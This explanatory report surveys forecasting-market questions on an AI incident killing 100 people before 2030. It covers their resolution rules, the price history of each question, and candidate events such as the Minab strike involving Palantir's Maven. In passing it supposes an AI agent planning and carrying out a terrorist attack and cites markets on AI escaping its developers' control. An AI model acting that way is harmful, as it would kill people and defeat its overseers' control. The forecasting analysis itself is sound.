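# Public forecasts of an AI incident that kills 100 people before 2030

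## What do the questions ask, and what would count as a Yes?

Metaculus and Manifold are forecasting platforms, websites where members of the public estimate the probability of future events. Since the early 2020s, their users have estimated the chance that an artificial intelligence system causes a disaster with about 100 deaths. Each question has written rules, called resolution criteria, that decide whether it resolves, or officially closes, as Yes or No. A question resolves as N/A if someone cancels it.

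The criteria for a Yes vary considerably. Most of the closest questions can resolve Yes if there is $1 billion of damage instead of 100 deaths, or they run past 2030, so their probabilities are not estimates of the chance of 100 deaths before 2030.

### How the platforms arrive at a probability

Metaculus users enter probabilities rather than place bets. They can revise their estimates as news comes in, and they receive scores that reward honest estimates, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. Metaculus publishes the median estimate, with more weight on recent ones, as the community prediction. Because it is a median, a few extreme forecasts barely move it.

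Manifold is a play-money market where users trade shares in a question's outcome using mana, a site currency that Manifold says nobody can convert to cash. A Yes share pays one mana if the answer turns out to be Yes, so a price of 0.30 corresponds to a 30% probability. Traders who think that is too low buy Yes shares, which pushes the price up. Any user can create a market. The creator usually decides the answer too, although Manifold can overrule the creator or cancel the market, as CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review* notes. A creator's replies to traders therefore matter almost as much as the formal criteria, and several of the finer distinctions below appear only in those replies.

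### The main questions

The closest question on Metaculus is whether an AI malfunction will, before 2032, lead to an event that causes at least 100 deaths, at least $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars, or both. A companion question has the same deadline but higher thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. "AI malfunction" here means an AI system behaving unexpectedly rather than carrying out a harmful order. Metaculus lists both questions as related reading beside a question on AI cyberattacks, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023).

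The nearest equivalent on the other site, Manifold, is Oleg Eterevsky's question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* Traders bet separately on each yearly deadline, from "2025 or earlier" to "2030 or earlier". The "2029 or earlier" option is equivalent to "before 2030".

A user called ScroogeMcDuck took a different approach and left money out. The series has eight markets, all with a deadline of 2040, which start at 100 deaths and rise tenfold at a time to one billion. The criteria appear, glossed word by word, on one of the higher rungs, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*

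Two smaller Manifold markets also count only deaths. *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* is the stricter of the two and requires at least 500 deaths before 2028. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* uses the definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project that classifies risks from AI.

| Question | Deadline | Deaths | Damage alternative | Causal test | One event or running total | Who decides |
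|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower threshold | Before 2032 | 100 | $1 billion (2021 dollars) | AI malfunction | One event | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | Before 2032 | 1,000 | $200 billion (2021 dollars) | AI malfunction | One event | Metaculus |
| Manifold, Eterevsky | End of each year, 2025 to 2030 | 100, or fewer if there is other damage | $1 billion, with each death worth $10 million | Direct result of an advanced AI's decisions, actions or output; impossible without it | One event | Eterevsky |
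| Manifold, ScroogeMcDuck | Before 2040 | 100 on the lowest rung | None | AI is the main cause, through malice, recklessness or poor judgement | Running total from one source | ScroogeMcDuck, once there is a consensus |
| Manifold, 500 deaths | Before 2028 | 500, within six months of the accident | None | AI is the direct cause of an accident | One accident; connected incidents within 24 hours merge | The creator, from official investigations |
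| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 1,000 | None | Use or misuse of a deployed AI is a primary cause | One incident or a linked chain | The creator or moderators, from official or major news reports |

### The damage alternative

A damage alternative is a clause that lets financial loss satisfy a question in place of deaths. Metaculus and Eterevsky both have one, but they work differently. The Metaculus question has two separate thresholds, and an event must clear at least one of them. Eterevsky puts everything on a single scale by pricing each death at $10 million. If *d* is the number of deaths and *m* the other damage in millions of dollars, his market resolves Yes when

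10*d* + *m* ≥ 1,000.

Eterevsky's market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths with no other damage would exactly reach its $1 billion threshold. Fewer deaths can also be enough if there is other damage. A crash that killed 90 people and destroyed a $100 million aircraft would qualify, as would an event that killed 40 people and caused $600 million of other damage. The second event would fall short of both thresholds on Metaculus.

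The amount of damage that counts the same as one death differs between questions. It is again $10 million on the lower Metaculus question but $200 million on the companion question, where a Yes is therefore much harder to reach through damage than through deaths. The figure is lowest, at $1 million, on Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which copies a 2024 question by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Traders there bet on the size of the worst AI-caused disaster by 2027, and a thousand deaths count the same as $1 billion in damage. The lowest band ends at 100 deaths or $100 million.

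Financial damage alone can also be enough for a Yes. Eterevsky's examples of qualifying incidents include an AI-led cyberattack that takes down a service as widely used as Gmail, provided that the damage is large enough and the attack would have been impossible without AI. He excludes some stock market losses, which would otherwise be the easiest way to reach a billion dollars. A fall in a company's share price because its chatbot said something embarrassing would not count, nor would an AI-triggered crash from which prices soon recover.

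### Malfunction or misuse

An early draft of the Metaculus question did not include the word "malfunction". Its author posted the draft on the discussion site LessWrong under the title *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, looking for events that would support the view that alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, is "a big deal". One commenter replied that the test had to separate cases where people needed a trustworthy AI and the system unexpectedly proved untrustworthy from cases where the AI performed reasonably well and the way people used it caused the disaster. The published title, which includes "malfunction", captures the first kind of case much better than the draft did, but it also excludes deliberate attacks, however large a part AI played in them.

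Eterevsky distinguishes cases by who does the planning. If a person merely tells an AI to cause a disaster and leaves the details to it, the event counts. It does not count if the AI served as a research assistant and had no overall control. Terrorists who use ChatGPT to build an ordinary bomb, which they could have made from a manual, would not produce a Yes, but he would count a new type of bomb that the chatbot invented and that made a much bigger explosion possible. Counting the new bomb is hard to reconcile with his rule on research assistants, since the terrorists would still be in charge. His test seems to be whether the AI made the harm possible.

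ScroogeMcDuck excludes cases where an AI correctly follows orders from someone with the authority to give them. This rules out an army's intended strike, but not an attack ordered by someone who stole the system. The 500-death market excludes all intentional acts. The 2035 market counts misuse if the AI had a direct part in operations, such as controlling a weapon or giving a go-ahead that people followed.

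Suppose a terrorist group tells an AI agent to plan and carry out an attack, gives it no further guidance, and 1,200 people die. Both Metaculus questions and the 500-death market would resolve No. Eterevsky's market would resolve Yes, and the 2035 market should too. ScroogeMcDuck's lowest rungs would probably also resolve Yes, since no authorised person gave the order.

### Human negligence

How to treat negligence may be the most consequential choice, because nearly every accident involves someone who could have prevented it. A trader asked Eterevsky about an operator who never made the regular checks on the AI that their contract required. He called it "a clear YES", because an incident caused by the unintended actions of a sufficiently general AI counts even if the operator failed to supervise it.

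The Metaculus questions reportedly exclude disasters caused by human negligence, including failure to monitor an AI properly. The 500-death market resolves No if an accident was caused primarily by human error, even if AI systems were involved, or if AI was only a contributing factor. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has the strictest exclusion, because it does not count incidents in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Companies that deploy AI in dangerous settings usually have some idea of what could go wrong, so this condition could disqualify many accidents that most people would blame on AI.

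Carlini's test depends on whether a person signed off on the AI's work. If an AI designs a bridge and no human reviews the design, a collapse is the AI's fault. If an engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes checks the design and approves it, the fault is the engineer's. Asked about a disastrous bug in code that a chatbot had written, Eterevsky similarly said he would hesitate to blame the AI fully if a human had reviewed, edited and submitted the code. So his generous rule on negligence covers a failure to check the AI's work, but may not cover checking it and missing the fault.

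The 2035 market has a middle position. It excludes cases whose primary cause is "solely" human error but allows people to share responsibility with the AI.

### Which systems count as AI

Eterevsky requires a "sufficiently advanced" model but sets no measurable bar for "advanced". He excludes traditional software bugs and failures of simple machine-learning models built for one narrow purpose, such as reading printed text or recognising speech. His list of qualifying incidents includes the crash of an aircraft piloted by an AI, and an AI pilot is arguably single-purpose too, so he must be considering sophistication as well as breadth. After a future crash, traders would have to guess whether he would consider the autopilot advanced enough.

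ScroogeMcDuck sets a much lower bar by counting any system, or group of systems, that relied on artificial intelligence for its decisions. The 2035 market requires only that people use the system outside a laboratory demonstration.

While the Metaculus question was still a draft, one commenter raised this difficulty by asking how much AI a system like MCAS, the automated flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, would need before a similar tragedy counted. The draft's author called it a great point but did not feel well placed to judge. The boundary matters because conventional automation already runs a lot of machinery that can kill people. The more of that automation a definition includes, the more ways there are to reach a Yes, and most of them have little to do with the advanced models that prompted these questions.

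### One event or many

Eterevsky's criteria require a single event and bar adding up separate incidents. He would therefore not count a fleet of driverless cars that killed ten people a month in separate crashes, even though it would pass 100 deaths in under a year. But his examples of what would count include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to commit suicide, and those deaths would be unlikely to all happen on one day. He seems, at least sometimes, to treat one system doing one kind of harm as a single event.

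ScroogeMcDuck requires the deaths to come from the same source but lets them accumulate, so one glitch that kills people over several months is one disaster. A self-driving fleet would count if a common fault caused all its crashes and most sensible people would call the cars' behaviour reckless or poor judgement. In December 2025 the creator of the 2035 market went further, saying that a fleet's deaths can add up to the threshold even if the cars are safer than human drivers, as long as investigators or major news organisations blame the AI. Other creators set short time limits. On the 500-death market, connected incidents count as one only if they occur within 24 hours and involve the same AI system, while Carlini allows three days.

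It is even harder to decide whether slower harms count. In Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >= 5000* Americans by the end of 2027, traders bet on which company would deserve most of the blame. Its creator, Nuño Sempere, declined to count deaths that might follow from health insurers' use of AI to deny care, because they were not "discrete enough". He then said he would count a rise in suicides if several academic studies or journalistic investigations attributed it to AI, although those deaths would be no more discrete. He gave both answers in January 2026 and acknowledges that the market depends on his judgement.

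Rob Bensinger, who writes on risks from AI, raised the same point about a Manifold question on whether there will be more than one year of more than 100 attributable deaths from "agentic" AI before an event that kills a billion people. He asked what "agentic" meant, and whether 100 deaths from the errors of AI medical assistants, spread over months or years, would be enough, or whether an AI had to blow up an office building. The creator answered no for the medical errors, reasoning that humans currently take responsibility for them, and "closer to yes" for the building. Bensinger proposed a cleaner question: would machine-learning systems directly cause 100 or more deaths in one sudden, dramatic disaster, like the September 11 attacks, before AI could do all the major kinds of work that human scientists do in at least one hard science? His version removes both the running total and the damage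 alternative, but it ties the deadline to a technical milestone instead of a date.

### Borderline cases

Eterevsky's rule is to resolve a year N/A if it contains at least one borderline incident but no clear one. A trader objected that N/A would take back profits people had already made, and suggested resolving to a percentage instead. Eterevsky replied that he would try to reach a definite Yes or No and might use 50% where he could not, but that finer gradations seemed too subjective. He has also promised not to bet on the market.

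ScroogeMcDuck has left at least one large case open. A trader asked about a laboratory that used AI to design a pathogen, which then escaped and killed millions. ScroogeMcDuck would be more inclined to count it the more the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the pathogen was, and less inclined the more obvious the staff's mistakes were or the worse the laboratory's safety record was.

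The 500-death market avoids much of this discretion by relying on official investigations, but these can take years after a major accident. The criteria set a deadline for the accident but not for the report, so a crash in late 2027 could leave the market unresolved long after that deadline.

### A question on 100 deaths alone before 2030

The plainest version of the question would have a threshold of 100 deaths and a deadline of 2030, and damage alone would not count as a Yes. Neither platform appears to have a live question like this. ScroogeMcDuck's market has the 100-death threshold but runs ten years too long. A Metaculus user drafted a question on whether a "rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously," would cause a given number of deaths before 2050, with 100 as the lowest option, but it was still waiting for a moderator's approval in December 2024. The AI questions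 Metaculus displayed in June 2026 included several with deadlines before 2030, on subjects such as employment and cybersecurity law, but none on 100 deaths.

A brief search found no market on 100 deaths from AI on Kalshi or Polymarket, where traders bet real money, though one may exist. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from the risk-forecasting group Sentinel, raises the idea of 100 Polymarket questions on the future of AI, each with $1 million of liquidity (money set aside so that traders can place large bets without moving the price much).

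## What probabilities have forecasters given, and how have they moved?

On Eterevsky's Manifold market, which also counts financial damage, the probability of "2029 or earlier" rose from 55% in April 2025 to 62% by the end of October. Metaculus users gave 80% to a similar event before 2032. The forecasts for deaths alone range from 21% to 78%, but they come from small markets with different deadlines or higher thresholds.

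Almost all of these probabilities date from 2025, and few earlier ones are available. The newest figures for the main questions are about a year old, so they cannot reflect events in 2026.

| Question | Event and deadline | Probability | Date | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eterevsky | $1 billion of damage, each death worth $10 million, by the end of 2029 | 62% | 30 October 2025 | 71 across all deadlines |
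| AI malfunction, lower threshold | 100 deaths or $1 billion, before 2032 | 80% | 17 November 2025 | 141 |
| AI malfunction, higher threshold | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, before 2032 | 40% | 17 November 2025 | 41 |
| ScroogeMcDuck | 100 deaths, before 2040 | 78% | 15 April 2025 | Not shown |
| 500-death market | 500 deaths in one accident, before 2028 | 21% | 15 December 2025 | 6 |
| Carlini's question | More than 100 deaths or $100 million, by 2027 | About 35% | 16 December 2025 | 3 |

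### Eterevsky's market, year by year

Traders on Eterevsky's Manifold market bet on six deadlines, so the prices reflect both when they expect an incident and how likely they think it is. The market had 70 traders on 7 April 2025. The prices were the same on 12 July and again on 22 July, but four of the six had changed by 30 October, when the market had 71 traders.

| Deadline | April and July 2025 | 30 October 2025 | April price adjusted for no incident by 30 October |
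|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or earlier | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 2026 or earlier | 34% | 25% | 25% |
| 2027 or earlier | 45% | 45% | 38% |
| 2028 or earlier | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| 2029 or earlier | 55% | 62% | 49% |
| 2030 or earlier | 71% | 71% | 67% |

The last column is there because a probability with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event. Suppose the April prices were right, and the 15% for 2025 was spread evenly over the rest of that year. About 11.7 points of it then belonged to the period before 30 October. If no incident qualified in that time, those points drop out and the remaining possibilities scale up to fill the whole. An April price *p* becomes

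(*p* − 0.117) / (1 − 0.117).

For 2026 this gives (0.34 − 0.117) / 0.883, or 25%, which matches the October price. An uneventful half-year would therefore be enough to explain the fall from 34% to 25%, so the fall is not evidence that traders had become less worried. With the same adjustment, the unchanged prices of 45% for 2027 and 71% for 2030 become small increases, and the rise for 2029 is 13 points instead of seven.

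Part of the 2029 rise looks like a correction of an odd price, though. The April prices implied a 4% chance of an incident in 2029 if none had happened before then, and a 36% chance in 2030 on the same condition. There is no obvious reason for such a jump. By October the two figures were 17% and 24%. A trader who noticed the gap could have bought "2029 or earlier" without learning anything new about AI. Total trading grew by only about 1,100 mana between late July and late October, so one or two people may have made all the changes.

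### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus showed a community prediction of 80% for the lower threshold on 21 October and 17 November 2025, beside the cyberattack question by dschwarz and will_aldred. The prediction had also been 80% early that year, probably in February or March. Because less time remained before 2032, the unchanged 80% implies that the yearly chance rose from about 21% to 23%. A rise that small could occur just because users did not update their forecasts.

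The forecast for the higher threshold moved much more. It was 25% in October 2024, when a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety cited it, and was still 25% in early 2025. By 19 October 2025 it had risen to 40%, the figure shown beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023).

Any event that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one, so dividing the higher threshold's probability by the lower one's gives the share of qualifying disasters that forecasters expect to be very large. That share rose from 31% in early 2025 to 50% in the autumn. The calculation is rough, because 141 people forecast one question and only 41 the other. Still, the change in 2025 was mostly in the expected severity of a disaster, since the probability of having one barely moved.

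### Converting the 2032 figure to 2030

The Metaculus deadline is two years too late for a comparison with Eterevsky's "2029 or earlier". The simplest way to convert it is to assume that the yearly chance, *h*, stays constant. From 17 November 2025 there were 6.12 years until the start of 2032 and 4.12 years until the start of 2030. A probability of 80% before 2032 leaves a 20% chance of getting through all 6.12 years without an incident:

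(1 − *h*)^6.12 = 0.20, so *h* ≈ 0.23.

The probability of at least one incident before 2030 is then

1 − (1 − *h*)^4.12 = 1 − 0.20^(4.12/6.12) ≈ 0.66.

An 80% chance before 2032 therefore becomes about 66% before 2030. Eterevsky's October prices give the assumption some support, because they imply a yearly chance that averages about 21% from 2026 to 2030 and doesn't rise steadily.

The risk may also grow as AI advances. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, reported that the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was mid-2030. The question required a system that could pass a very hard Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and score highly on tests of knowledge and coding. Forecasters who expect such systems to cause the worst accidents should put more of their 80% into 2030 and 2031. If the rate of qualifying events grew by half every year, an 80% chance before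 2032 would correspond to only a 47% chance before 2030.

The converted 66% is close to Eterevsky's 62%, even though the two questions treat misuse differently. Both questions also count incidents that cause enough damage, whatever the death toll, so neither figure is the chance that 100 people die.

### Markets on deaths alone

On 15 April 2025, ScroogeMcDuck's series of markets on Manifold stood at 78% for at least 100 deaths before 2040, 60% for 1,000 and 36% for 10,000. The prices fell more slowly for higher death tolls, to 29% for 100,000, 25% for a million, 18% for ten million, 16% for 100 million and 7% for a billion. They imply that a disaster that killed at least 10,000 people would have about a 70% chance of killing at least a million. Traders seem to have had two quite different events in mind, a limited accident and a catastrophe that nobody could contain.

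Converting the 78% to a 2030 deadline does not work, because the gap is ten years instead of two and the result depends almost entirely on how one assumes the risk changes over time. A constant yearly chance would give 38% before 2030, but a rate that grew by half every year would give about 2%.

ScroogeMcDuck also ran a series with a deadline of 2029. In early 2025, the probability of 1,000 deaths in that series was about 55%, with fewer than 15 traders. This is the closest thing to a high probability of mass deaths this decade on a question where damage could not count in place of deaths. But it fits badly with the 60% for the same number of deaths before 2040, which would leave only five percentage points for the eleven years in between.

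The 500-death market on Manifold stood at 21% on 15 December 2025, with six traders. Eterevsky's "2027 or earlier", which has the same deadline, had stood at 45% six weeks before. The 500-death market's stricter criteria should lower its probability, but the prices do not show how much of the gap is due to those criteria.

Carlini's question brings money back in. On 16 December 2025 the three traders on Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* had these prices for the worst disaster by 2027:

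| Deaths, or the same number of millions of dollars | Probability |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 64% |
| 100 to 500 | 14% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 5% |
| Over 100,000 | 5% |

The site also displayed an expected size of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that average comes from the 5% probability assigned to the top band, so it is a poor guide to a typical outcome. The traders gave a 15% chance to a disaster of $1 billion or more, well below Eterevsky's prices for 2026 or 2027.

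Another Manifold market whose criteria can be met by either deaths or damage does end before 2030, but its thresholds are far higher. In early 2025 it put the probability of a disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage at 32%. It includes misuse of AI as well as accidents, and $100 billion of damage is a much easier threshold to reach than a million deaths.

### Missing years

A search found no prices from 2022 or 2023 for any of these questions, and the only figure from 2024 is the 25% that the Samotsvety forecaster cited. Traders were already arguing over Eterevsky's rules by April 2024, so his market has at least a year of prices before the first one in the table. Metaculus plots a timeline on each question's page, which should show how the forecast came to be 80%. The site's draft question on deaths from a rogue AI, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously,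 cause...*, had no forecasts in December 2024, so it provides no earlier figures.

The only forecasts for 2026 are on related questions. One is whether an AI will escape its developers' control and do more than $100 million of damage during the year, a tenth of Eterevsky's threshold. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* rose from 22% on 19 April 2026, with 23 traders, to 25% on 9 May, with 26 traders. The probability should have fallen a little as less time remained for an incident, so the rise is slightly larger than it looks, but it covers only three weeks and three new traders.

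Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, a market on a rogue AI that kills a million people, gave 3% to the 2030 option on 7 February 2026. Its prices, number of traders (eight) and total amount traded (338 mana) had all been the same in June 2025, so nobody had placed a bet in about eight months. An unchanged price can therefore mean that nobody was trading, which may also explain why the April and July prices on Eterevsky's market were identical.

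The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, is more recent, but its forecast period runs to 2050. The median forecast for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by then was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range questions).

### Model releases and forecasters' own reasons

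Eterevsky's prices stayed flat between early April and late July 2025, while OpenAI released o3, Anthropic released Claude 4 and xAI released Grok 4. The prices then moved at some point between 22 July and 30 October. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so traders may have been reacting to those models, but the timing fits anything else that happened in those 14 weeks equally well. Nobody commented on the market between April and October, so there is no explanation from traders there. The rise from 25% to 40% on Metaculus is even harder to match to a release, because it could have come at any time between early 2025 and mid-October.

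Forecasters who explained themselves did not mention a particular model. On Manifold, one trader who bought 100 mana of Yes on the 2035 market linked to a 2024 New York Times article on AI weapons in Ukraine. The trader thought it likely that such weapons would kill more than 1,000 people within ten years.

A forecaster at Samotsvety gave a fuller account, for a much larger disaster: at least a million deaths from AI in a single year of the next ten. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in that period at about 40%. The chance of a million deaths was 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not, which works out as

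0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

An impressive new model could substantially change the forecast of someone who reasons like this. If it raised their estimate of the chance of superintelligence from 40% to 50%, their final figure would rise from 40% to 45%. Releases could plausibly move forecasts this way, but there is no direct evidence that this happened to these forecasts in 2025.

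## Has a qualifying event already happened?

No event so far clearly meets the criteria of any of the main questions, but one comes close. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The US military was using an AI-enabled targeting system, and press reports partly blamed how much staff relied on it. Other well-known cases more clearly fall short of the criteria.

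| Case | Deaths or damage | Main obstacle to a Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike, February 2026 | At least 156 deaths on most counts | People may have caused it, not the AI |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | The software was conventional |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Billions of dollars | No evidence that AI wrote the faulty code |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Separate deaths | They may not be one event |
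| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | No agreed total | Separate attacks, mostly possible without AI |

### What happened at Minab

The death toll is uncertain, but every recent count is well above 100. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168. Eterevsky counts each death as $10 million, so 156 deaths amount to $1.56 billion. The strike would still reach his $1 billion threshold if that count were 56 too high.

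The mistake began with outdated information at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the building as a military target because it had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, as Just Security explains. Between 2013 and 2016 the site became a separate, fenced-off school with bright paint and playgrounds. An analyst noticed changes there years before the strike, but the military missed the analyst's note, and its systems did not share information with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

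More recent warnings also came from alerts built into the Pentagon's own software for preparing targets. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to recheck the outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

### The role of Maven

The AI is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets, and helps staff choose weapons. With its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

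Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the military's internal review, gave the most detailed account of Maven's part in the strike. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven then included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

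*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had given a different account in March. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were at fault, and that the compound had probably been on a target list the US had built over decades. Software that compares old and new satellite images could have revealed the change if a reviewer had asked for a comparison. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Maven could have recommended a site that people had put on the list years before. But Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so their description of Maven's role deserves more weight.

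Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The head of Palantir's UK business has said that a human always makes the final decision, according to MyJoyOnline. A human may well have made the final decision at Minab, but that does not show how carefully anyone checked the recommendation.

The Pentagon's findings might settle much of this. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that Central Command received them in April and that publication was delayed for further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to publish them. The Pentagon had still not published anything by 26 November, so the reported causes all come from leaks.

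### Eterevsky's test

Eterevsky's Manifold page lists a qualifying incident that is close to Minab. In it, AI-led military hardware makes a strike that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened if people had directed it manually. Both conditions are difficult to apply to Minab.

Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the strike was aimed at the school building. The US government rejects the mission's findings. Even if the mission is right, the officers may have believed the building was part of a naval base. Eterevsky has not explained whether a strike counts as unintended if it hits the intended building but kills people the officers did not mean to kill.

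The second condition requires a guess about what would have happened without Maven. Manual targeting would have used the same outdated label, and US forces have made similar mistakes before. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. In 1988 the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, with no AI involved.

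On the other hand, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. A slower campaign might have struck fewer sites on the first day and left more time to check each one. An older strike plan would be the best evidence of whether Maven made a difference. If the building was already scheduled for an early attack, the strike would probably have happened anyway. If it was one of thousands of low-priority entries until Maven moved it up, the case for a Yes would be much stronger.

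Such evidence may not exist. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a US military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether other strikes had used AI. Pentagon data from 2024 show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. But that comparison helps little in judging Minab, where the problem was an old label on a building rather than an error in recognizing an object.

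Eterevsky also requires a sufficiently advanced AI. Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which would meet that condition much more easily than software that merges databases. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic denied that Claude drew up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also found that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role.

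The ignored warnings would not rule out a Yes under his generous rule on negligence. But he was thinking of an AI that did something unintended, whereas Maven seems to have passed on a human mistake. No or N/A looks more likely than Yes on the evidence so far.

An N/A resolution could affect more than one year, because each of his options covers everything up to its deadline. In an example he gave traders, a borderline incident made the 2026 option N/A, and a clear one in 2027 made the 2027 and 2028 options Yes. He did not explain what would happen if no clear incident followed. On one reading, Minab would remain the only candidate, so "2029 or earlier" would also be N/A.

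### The Metaculus test

Minab fits the lower Metaculus question worse, because it is hard to call Maven's part in it a malfunction. The military's own records listed the site as a target, so one would expect the system to recommend it. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed. The question also reportedly excludes human negligence, which would cover officials who ignored warnings.

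The answer could change if the inquiry found a fault in the software, such as Maven hiding a warning it was supposed to display or giving the school a high priority that nothing in its data supported. None of the leaks describe such a fault. The failure of separate databases to share an analyst's note is a serious flaw in the military's systems, but it is not AI behaving unexpectedly.

### ScroogeMcDuck's test

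Under ScroogeMcDuck's exclusion for authorised orders, the question would resolve No if Maven only processed targets that US commanders had chosen. The outcome is less clear if Maven mistakenly recommended a target and humans approved it. The order would then have come after the AI's mistake, and a trader could argue that Maven showed the "poor judgement" the criteria require.

The answer would depend on what information Maven had. If it had access to the analyst's note or recent images of the playground and recommended the school anyway, its judgement was poor. If it had only the outdated label, the people who maintained the records are a more obvious main cause. There is also no consensus, which ScroogeMcDuck is waiting for.

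Nobody appears to have published a ruling on Minab for any of these three questions, but two public catalogues include the strike. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1492 and names both Maven and Claude, but with the words "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title. The other catalogue is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI-generated entry, *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), describes Maven as having directly contributed to a lethal strike. The OECD says the monitor's entries are not its official views. Both catalogues can include incidents in which the deaths would have happened without AI, so a listing is weak evidence for a Yes.

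The looser causal test in the 2035 market on Manifold might suit Minab better, but that market requires 1,000 deaths.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 and killed 157. In both crashes, the aircraft's MCAS software received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each crash meets the death threshold even if a question requires 100 deaths in a single incident.

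Both crashes happened before the questions opened, but they help show what a future crash would need to qualify. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. Eterevsky excludes traditional software, so he would not count it. ScroogeMcDuck might, but only if he treated any automated decision as artificial intelligence.

If MCAS had been a trained neural network, the objection that it wasn't AI would no longer apply, but the objection about negligence under the Metaculus question probably still would. Investigators also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, the regulator's approval of the design and, for the Lion Air crash, maintenance. The same human failures could contribute to an accident involving an AI system.

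### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of large US companies at $5.4 billion. Eterevsky's market and the lower Metaculus question both count financial losses even if no one dies, and this figure is several times the amount either one requires.

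About a month later, a trader suggested on Eterevsky's page that a qualifying incident might already have happened if ChatGPT or something similar had written the bug. Eterevsky replied with his ruling on code that a human has reviewed. He compared such help to autocomplete, which many programmers use without anyone blaming AI for their bugs. The comparison works less well for code that an AI agent writes and releases with little human review.

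CrowdStrike traced the crash to an ordinary programming error. The update required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and a checking tool failed to catch the mismatch. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to detect attacks, but that part did not cause the outage. To argue that the outage was an AI incident, someone would need records showing that an AI had written the faulty code and that nobody had properly reviewed it.

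Another trader had told Eterevsky earlier, in about April 2024, that such an incident "already has" happened. Eterevsky asked which incident the trader meant, but the page still had no answer a year later.

### Suicides linked to chatbots

Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of people who had long conversations with their chatbots. These deaths happened separately, often months apart. Eterevsky's single-event rule seems to exclude them, although his own example of 100 chatbot suicides suggests that he might make an exception. He would also need to decide whether a chatbot is still the same system after its maker replaces the underlying model.

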